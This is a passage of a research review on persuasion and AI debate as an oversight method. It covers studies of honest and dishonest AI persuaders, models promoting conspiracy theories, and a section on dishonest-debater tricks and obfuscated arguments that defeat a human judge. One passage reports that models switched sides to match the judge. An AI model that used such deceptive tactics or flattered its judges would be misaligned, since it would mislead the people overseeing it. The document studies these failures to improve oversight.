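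In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating* (2019), Durmus and Cardie predicted the overall winners of 1,635 of the longer debates. Language alone gave 60% accuracy, and information about the debaters and voters gave 68%. A debater's record of past wins was the best single predictor, at 66%, while similarity to the audience gave 63%. This fits the pessimists' view that skill matters, although past winners may also attract votes by reputation. In *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time* (2019), Luu, Tan and Smith found that debaters on the site tended to improve with time. On ChangeMyView, frequent challengers succeeded more often than others but didn't get better with practice.

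Both sites have unusual audiences. People post on ChangeMyView because they are willing to reconsider, so most audiences are probably harder to persuade. Voters on debate.org chose which debates to judge, and may have chosen subjects they already felt strongly about. Most of the questions also have no known answer, so we can't tell whether the voters' prior beliefs led them to reject good arguments or protected them from clever false ones.

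### Answering a science denier

Scientists have answered some questions that the public still argues about, such as whether vaccines are safe, so researchers can measure whether a debate moves people toward the scientific answer. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) did this in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about a vaccine against an invented disease and one about climate change.

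Every participant heard or read a science denier. In the vaccine example, he said that nobody should expect people to get vaccinated until the vaccine was 100% safe. In the first version, nobody replied. In the second, an advocate for science answered with facts about the vaccine's safety. In the third, the advocate pointed out the denier's technique of demanding something that no medical product can offer. The fourth version combined the two replies.

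Participants rated their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the discussion. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. An improvement of half a standard deviation would move a person from the middle of a group to above about 69% of its members.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
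| With any reply, compared with none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| With facts, compared with no facts | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| With the technique exposed, compared with not | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| With both kinds of reply, compared with one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

Replying clearly helped. Replying with facts worked about as well as exposing the technique, and the small extra gain from combining them could be due to chance. But in five of the six experiments, people still tended to end up further from the scientific position than they started, even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise scientists to join a discussion that will happen anyway, but to stay away if their refusal would cancel it.

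In debate-research terms, hearing both sides was better than hearing only a dishonest consultant, but worse than hearing nobody. This could easily happen when judges start close to the right answer, because they have more room to move away from it than toward it. The format may also have helped the denier, who spoke first and faced a single reply. Because the disease was invented, participants knew nothing else about the vaccine, so it wasn't necessarily irrational for them to become slightly more doubtful after hearing an objection.

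The style of a reply may matter less than whether anyone replies. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports the finding in its title, but *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* warns that replying with memes may be counterproductive.

### Do corrections backfire?

Mercier considers backfire effects extremely rare, but some earlier experiments had found them. In one, people who distrusted vaccines became more convinced of a misconception after reading why it was wrong. If backfire were common, an honest debater who told a hostile judge the truth could strengthen the judge's false belief.

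Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebutting a vaccine denier backfires, even among the people most expected to react that way. When nobody answered the denier, American conservatives' support for vaccination fell by about 9 to 11 points more than liberals' on a 100-point scale. A reply improved conservatives' scores by about 14 or 15 points and liberals' by 5 to 7, removing most of the gap. People with little confidence in vaccines benefited at least as much as others.

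This is fairly good evidence that people don't simply ignore arguments that threaten their beliefs. If they did, the reply should have helped these groups least. But Schmid and Betsch hadn't planned their experiments around these comparisons, and the German experiments showed no similar difference between conservatives and others. Prior beliefs can also change how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved on consultancy by about 15% for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 but only 5% for sceptical ones.

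Few researchers now treat backfire as a general rule. Brewminate's *Talking to Science Deniers Is Not Entirely Hopeless* says that even the researchers whose results popularized the idea no longer embrace it. It cites a 2021 article by one of them, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who argued that corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the gain often fades, or politicians and the media overwhelm it by repeating the false claim.

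Schmid and Betsch measured attitudes straight after the discussion, so their results can't show how long the benefit lasts. This matters a great deal for public health campaigns, but less for a debate judge, who gives a verdict immediately.

### Equal time for unequal positions

Debate gives both sides equal time, even if nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Critics call this false balance when it happens in the news. For example, a programme about climate change that invites one climate scientist and one denier may lead viewers to conclude that experts are evenly divided.

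*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this happens even when people know how many experts are on each side. It used real opinions from a panel of leading American economists. For example, 93% of them agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. All 393 participants saw the percentages for one issue. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

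Reading the two comments made people think that the economists agreed less and that there was less of a basis for government policy. The comments had this effect mainly on issues where nearly all the economists agreed, and made little difference where the panel was divided.

Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, then estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Those who also read extracts from the best and worst reviews were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, although they knew how he had chosen the extracts. The effect was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for an acclaimed film was 88.4 out of 100 with the extracts and 90.0 without. The effect was larger in a version where participants had to rate each extract, so it might be larger in a debate, where judges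 have to pay attention to both sides.

Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, which can differ from what those people believed themselves. But a debate judge who can't assess the evidence may well rely on expert opinion, so misjudging how far experts agree could lead the judge to a wrong verdict.

One remedy is to state the weight of the evidence openly. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views made people think scientists agreed less, even when the consensus appeared beside those views. Northwestern University (2022), describing the research, reported that reminding people of the consensus reduced the deniers' influence. The remedy probably works only in part, because the comments still affected Koehler's participants when they had exact figures in front of them.

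*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two other remedies in mock television discussions about vaccination, with 887 participants. It found no evidence that changing the line-up from three advocates and three deniers to five advocates and one denier helped, even when every guest spoke. A short explanation of false balance before the discussion did help, whether or not an advocate then answered the denier. The participants were highly educated, and many were students, so the explanation might work less well on other people.

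It would be easy to give debate judges a similar warning that equal time doesn't imply equal evidence. But the warning couldn't show which side has more evidence, and on unsettled questions there may be no expert consensus to report.

### Four months of argument about the future

A single reply or a few rounds of argument may be too little to change a settled opinion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer, from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people estimate the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and catastrophes caused by AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 of them as experts and 80 as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

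Participants first made forecasts alone and later discussed them in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to persuade each other honestly, unlike debaters rewarded only for winning.

They still converged very little. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

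The organisers suggest that people look more freely for evidence that supports their view when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, which makes the stalemate harder to interpret. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

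Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the four AI benchmarks that had resolved, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become even cheaper than the superforecasters did.

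Across all participants, accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought the coming century would be, so the experts' better record on AI doesn't show that they are right about extinction. We therefore can't tell whether four months of argument failed to spread the right answer or whether both sides were right to find the other's case unconvincing.

However, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and producing it didn't require anyone to change their mind.

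## Are false claims harder to argue for than true ones?

The forecasters gained nothing by misleading each other, but a debater with the wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues expect that debater to lose because a false account is harder to maintain than a true one. If they are right, persuaders should move people toward true answers more easily than toward false ones.

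### Telling who is lying

People are bad at telling from a short encounter whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they leaned toward believing what they heard.

Judging a debate is slightly easier than judging one speaker alone, because the judge can compare two speakers, one of whom is defending the wrong answer. Bond and DePaulo's average figures imply that someone who picked the more honest-seeming of two strangers, when one of them was lying, would be right about 57% of the time.

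People are still poor at detecting lies, but the studies mostly test how they judge demeanour. Participants couldn't look anything up, and nobody pointed out the flaws in a lie. Those who watched silent video barely beat chance, while those who read transcripts did better, so the words were more useful than the speaker's appearance. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which could count against an honest but clumsy speaker. A written debate between AI systems removes most of these impressions. Poor lie detection is therefore a reason not to rely on a judge's instincts, but weak evidence about whether an opponent can refute a lie.

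### The same persuader on both sides

A better test is to have the same persuaders argue for both right and wrong answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them.

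People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest human partners raised this to 78.0% and dishonest ones lowered it to 62.4%, a change of 7.8 percentage points each way. Claude raised it to 82.4% when honest and lowered it to 55.1% when dishonest. Partners were honest about half the time, so on average human partners made no difference to accuracy and Claude lowered it slightly.

On balance, an honest Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, while a dishonest Claude spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. By that measure, truth had a large advantage. Lying seems to have worked at least as well as telling the truth overall, but most people already had the right answer, so the honest Claude had fewer mistakes to correct than the dishonest one had right answers to spoil.

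The result is different again when measured in odds. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of being right. An honest Claude roughly doubled those odds, and a dishonest Claude roughly halved them. If the two influences simply combined, a judge who heard both would be about as accurate as one who heard neither. Debate would then help only if rebuttal helped, and these persuaders had no opponent to rebut them.

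Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions. This time lying had the stronger effect, dividing the odds by about 2.2, while honesty multiplied them by about 1.7.

There was one sign that lying puts a persuader at a disadvantage. Over the ten questions, people became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, but not clearly less willing when it argued for a right one. After quiz takers had confidently kept a right answer against Claude's advice, they followed 60.5% of its later advice, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They seem to have used the questions they could answer to judge how much to trust Claude on the others. A debate judge could do the same, but only if some of the questions were easy enough for her to answer herself.

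### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change believers' minds. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who discussed something else with the model. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again two months later.

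The model did this almost entirely with true statements. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims true and none false.

*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers about errors in it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and made a mistake in merging the data. The main result seems to have survived. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 still show belief falling by about 20%, and Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) describes newer work suggesting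 that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

So true arguments can move people who strongly believe something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false arguments work equally well. In similar conversations with 3,996 Americans, an AI model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, so there was about as much room to raise belief as to lower it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In most versions of the experiment, the model was free to make things up.

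The table compares these results with those from the quiz. It counts every conspiracy theory as false.

| Persuader | What changed | Points toward the truth | Points toward the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Quiz accuracy | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz accuracy | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Quiz accuracy | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Belief in the theory | 12.1 | 13.6 |
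| Standard GPT-4o | Belief in the theory | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | Belief in the theory | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Belief in the theory | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Belief in the theory | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | Belief in the theory | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Neither side had a consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. Participants rated the arguments for a theory as somewhat stronger than the arguments against it. But large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory when the model argued against it, while 7% moved that far toward it when the model argued in favour. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and so lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it.

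Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but about as good at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did try, it was less persuasive. This is encouraging for debate, because an opponent who exposed every false claim might have a similar effect.

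It would not remove the effect entirely, though, because a persuader can mislead people with true statements. An accurate account of a past government cover-up, for example, can make people suspect another one where there is none. Even without the instruction to be accurate, the conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. An honest opponent would have to explain what the true claims left out, which is harder than pointing to a false one.

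After a model had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is the closest these studies came to a rebuttal, but it was easier than rebutting a claim in a debate, where the judge doesn't know which side to distrust and the dishonest side can answer back.

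In studies of political persuasion, researchers can check a model's claims even when nobody knows the right position on the issue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the claims less accurate.

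Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' ability to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, so the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A model that produces information this way may simply make more mistakes. But without an opponent to point them out, the mistakes hardly make the model less persuasive, so training for persuasion alone is unlikely to remove them.

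### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied debates between AI models, looking at what the debaters believed rather than what was true. They asked four models hundreds of questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. The models then debated 145 of these questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

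All four debaters did better when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared single arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence.

The judge's own beliefs could explain this. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. Models with similar training probably agree on many moral questions, so a debater that argued for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's belief too. If so, the result is better evidence that a judge's prior beliefs affect its decisions than that lying is hard. Nobody knows the correct answers to most of these questions, so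 the experiment can't show whether the judge became more accurate.

Two other findings are less encouraging for debate. When Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge who would disagree with it, the model often switched to the judge's side. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, much like the last team in Barnes and McPartlon's tournament.

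### How dishonest debaters adapted

An OpenAI team tested debate on physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track, and wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. The team chose judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but got at least one easier physics problem wrong. *Debate update*, which describes work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, lists the tricks that dishonest debaters could use and the rules the team introduced to stop them.

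One trick of dishonest debaters was to avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from their weak points. So the team made both sides state explicit claims, and each round continued with an objection to one of them. A dishonest debater could then make several claims that were true separately but misleading together. In response, the team let the honest side argue about whether the claims supported the answer.

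Dishonest debaters also used vague terms and decided later what they had meant. For AI debaters, the proposed solution is to save a copy of the system whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and because the copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, it can't adapt its answer to what came later. Nobody can copy a person, so in one version of the human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

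Overconfidence was another problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate in 98 of 100 such cases, so a rule that only counts wins rewards exaggeration. The team switched to a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under that score, the dishonest debater would gain a little in each of those 98 cases but lose more than 250 times that amount in each of the other two.

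A dishonest debater could also keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of debaters' scores for choosing which claim to pursue. Together, these rules dealt with most of the tricks, but the team found no rule for obfuscated arguments.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about counting primes, Alice had to divide her false total between two halves of the range, and Bob could always tell which half was wrong. Debate fails if Bob can't tell which half is wrong.

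Suppose a quick test shows that a very large number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The number must have a factor no larger than its square root. Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime. She picks a point below the square root and claims first that there is no factor below that point, and second that there is none between that point and the square root. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true claim and Alice wins.

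Alice can make Bob's task harder by dividing the range again. If the number has only one factor in the range, then after ten divisions there are 1,024 claims and just one is false. Bob's chance of picking it is less than 0.1%. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, but she can use this strategy without knowing.

*Debate update* describes how to build such arguments on other subjects. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it. At least one of these two steps must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater then defends each step the same way, until the argument has many steps, nearly all of them true.

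The team could build an argument like this for every physics question it studied. The judge sees a long argument in which any step that someone checks is very likely to be correct. The honest debater says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. In the example about factors, he could explain that finding factors is very hard, so his failure to find one proves nothing. In the physics debates, the honest side had no equally simple explanation for why the flaw was hard to find.

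A dishonest debater can win by making a long argument if the judge trusts such arguments, but the judge can't just reject them, because honest ones may look the same. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments and reached about 30 steps in each before they were half finished. At the end of one line of argument, the debaters might disagree only about whether a step was certain or 96% likely. To choose correctly, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step, which is too much to ask of someone who doesn't know physics. If the judge distrusts long arguments, a dishonest debater can also defeat a sound one by saying that it probably has a flaw she can't find.

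An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false, and even have a correct argument for the opposite, without being able to refute the false argument. This is a serious problem for the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Expertise may not help enough, because someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach is wrong, but a layperson cannot check that feeling.

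Checking every step would expose the flaw, but then there would be little point in a debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version of the argument simple enough for a person to check may be far too long for even the AI to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough for someone to search for a flaw, or that still hold if a few steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

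*Debate update* gives examples but no win rates, so it doesn't show how often obfuscated arguments would defeat a good opponent. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team said it hadn't tested this systematically. These arguments were also less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, because dishonest debaters had simpler tricks. But the team suspected that AI systems might be better than people at building obfuscated arguments.

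### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that in obfuscated arguments, the dishonest side can use an easy strategy to force the honest side to solve a much harder problem. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a way to correct this imbalance in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover can't show to be wrong; it doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument.

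Suppose a dishonest prover makes 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Together, these estimates allow for one false claim, which is enough to make the conclusion wrong. The prover could successfully challenge an estimate only if it knew whether that claim was the false one. Since it can't find the flaw either, obfuscation no longer helps it.

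But a dishonest estimator can use the same method against an honest prover. If all 1,000 claims are true, an estimate of 99.9% for each is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is very hard to establish in a debate. Together, the 1,000 small errors still make it seem that there may be a flaw somewhere. If the prover divides each claim into another 1,000, the errors could be as small as one in a million.

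The procedure therefore works only if the honest side has a stable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. They prove that an honest debater with such an argument can win without needing much more computing power than the opponent. An honest debater whose only argument depends on every one of 1,000 steps has no such guarantee, even if all the steps are true. Like Alice when exactly 50 of 99 papers supported her claim, she has to look for a more stable argument.

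Nobody knows how many important questions have a right answer supported by an argument that survives a few small errors. The mathematics can't settle this, because it depends on the arguments available in each subject. Researchers could start with the physics problems, by checking whether the right answer about the iceberg has such an argument.

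## Debates with known answers: do judges become more accurate?

The OpenAI team published no accuracy figures for its physics debates, but other researchers have measured human judges' accuracy on questions with known answers. In these experiments, the judges' accuracy after a debate equals the honest side's win rate.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, with an answer key. People can usually work out the answer if they have read the text, but otherwise they can do little better than guess. This gives the debaters, who have read the text, knowledge that the judge lacks.

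Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people who knew a text write a convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the whole text then read both cases and chose an answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. Neither writer replied to the other, so this was closer to double consultancy than to debate. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up the same year, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges again did about as well with the arguments as without them.

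In the first study, people did become more accurate when they saw extracts that someone had chosen from the story. They could apparently use evidence from the text, but explanations of what the story meant added little, because dishonest writers could supply them as easily as honest ones.

Michael and colleagues got a much better result in 2023. As before, the debaters had read the text and the judge hadn't, but these debaters were experienced and could show the judge short quotations. The judge could also question them, and the exchange could run for several rounds. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time in debate, compared with 74% in consultancy. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

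Michael and colleagues then examined why judges chose wrong answers. They attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which a good debater might learn to avoid. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant would presumably do better. They also compared their human debaters and consultants with AI models, which were less skilled at the time. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with AI debaters, but less accurate with human consultants than with AI consultants.

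In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models but kept the hidden text and the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

Some of that 28-point gain must come from judges seeing parts of the story. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to what an opponent adds, because consultants could quote the text too.

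Khan and colleagues also made their AI debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of a speech and choosing the one most likely to convince. This made judges better at finding the truth. Together with the comparison between human and AI debaters, the result is some of the best evidence that skill helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one. However, both sides could quote the text they were debating, and picking the best of several drafts optimizes for persuasiveness much less than long training does.

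### Why quotations may need a reply

At least four things changed between the null results and the gains. The debates got longer, the debaters got better, judges could ask questions, and quotations became central to the exchange. Because these changed together, we can't tell from the experiments how much each one mattered. They might also depend on each other.

Suppose a judge must decide why a ship's captain turns back. The right answer is that he is short of fuel, and the wrong one is that he fears a mutiny. The dishonest debater quotes a line in which the captain glances nervously at his crew. If the debate ended there, the judge might well choose the wrong answer. The honest debater then quotes the next line, in which the captain wonders how to tell the crew that they won't make it to port.

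Neither debater can invent a quotation, so the judge doesn't have to trust either of them. But a real quotation can mislead if the other side can't supply the context. In a one-turn debate, the honest side would have to guess which quotation its opponent would choose, but with a reply it only has to answer the one actually used. Milgrom and Roberts's model has the same structure, in that nobody can forge facts and an opponent reveals whatever the other side left out.

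This explanation fits the results, but if it is right, Parrish and colleagues should also have found some gain from their second round, and they didn't. Perhaps a single reply was too short, or their writers were less practised than Michael and colleagues' debaters.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about, unlike a story they haven't read. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650, and drew 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. It is true, but someone who strongly favours masks might be inclined to reject it.

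OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters, who could cite reference sources, and also played the consultant. The debates lasted three rounds, and judges could question either side. Each judge completed several sessions and gave an answer before and after each one.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, honest consultant | 218 | 62% | 84% |
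| Consultancy, dishonest consultant | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Consultancy overall | 448 | 61% | 60% |

These figures resemble the invented ones in the worked example at the start. By the same calculation, consultancy would beat debate if the consultant told the truth more than about 70% of the time.

Debate, however, increased the advantage of arguing for the right answer, while consultancy slightly reduced it. Before anyone spoke, judges accepted the right answer about 25 percentage points more often than the wrong one. A lone consultant got the right answer accepted 84% of the time and the wrong one 63% of the time, which narrowed the gap to 21 points. Debate widened it to 40 points.

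For every 100 debates, about 17 judges moved from a wrong answer to the right one, but about 10 moved from the right answer to a wrong one.

Debates raised accuracy by 7 points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group, at 15 points compared with 5 for sceptics, because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy from 63% to 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. The 5-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

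The sceptics' beliefs may also have hindered them little. They began with 62% of the debate claims right, compared with 64% for the other group, so their general attitude to COVID-19 hardly affected their accuracy on these claims. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sceptics will listen to a debate, but weaker evidence that a debate can overcome a false belief.

Among judges who began confident in the wrong answer, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate's advantage was with judges who began confident in the right answer. It talked 13% of them out of it, compared with 27% for consultancy.

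Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

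The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change, and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead for COVID-19 was 10 points, so it was presumably smaller for climate. Only 68 people judged the 448 COVID-19 sessions, so a few unusually good or bad judges could have affected the result more than if each session had a different judge.

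### Science that few people know about

The most recent of these experiments to compare debate with consultancy used no hidden documents. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the imaging of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One statement in each pair was true. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, relying on knowledge from its training. The judges were members of the public, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

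Participants first said what they believed about the general subject, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and given up because such flights weren't viable. Participants then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

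The honest debater in this example pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, a strong point because it contradicts the idea that supersonic passenger flight never worked. But in the same speech, it said that the ban, which it dated to 1973, had restricted a functioning market, even though Concorde didn't enter service until three years later. The dishonest debater could have attacked this, but in the opening round it only insisted that the research had failed.

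The experiment involved 507 people, but the main result comes from 92 of them in the debate condition, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

### How much of the gain is real?

The 16-point gain is hard to interpret because the two groups started ten points apart and the debate group started below chance. A group that does unusually badly on a first test tends to do better on a second one even if nothing happens in between, because some of its bad luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

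Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem. After the debates, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right, compared with 39 of 80 (49%) after consultancy. If the two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. It also isn't clear that the debate group did better than guessing, since 92 coin flips would land at least this far from an even split about one time in six.

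More people in the consultancy group held the true general belief (60%, compared with 51% in the debate group), but this accounts for only about two of the ten points in the starting gap. Debate finished ahead of consultancy both among people with the true belief (70% to 58%) and among those with the false one (44% to 34%), though the groups are small.

Judging by how many people changed their answers in each direction, regression to the mean probably explains about a quarter of the gain, and it would be hard to make it explain more than about half. If everyone in the debate group had guessed again, about 46 would have been right the second time, which would explain eight of the 15 extra right answers. But half the group would then have changed their answers, and only a quarter, or 23 people, did. If those 23 had been a random selection from the group, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the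 right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, for a net gain of four. In fact, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 moved away from it.

Two more groups read the debates and answered again before discussing them with others. They began close to 50%, so regression to the mean is hardly a concern.

| Group | People | Right before | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
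| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51%) | 18 | 16 | 39 (49%) |
| Debate, no discussion afterwards | 92 | 38 (41%) | 4 | 19 | 53 (58%) |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 66 (52%) | 7 | 21 | 80 (63%) |
| Debate, before talking to AI models | 105 | 53 (50%) | 14 | 18 | 57 (54%) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 (48%) | 25 | 58 | 190 (59%) |

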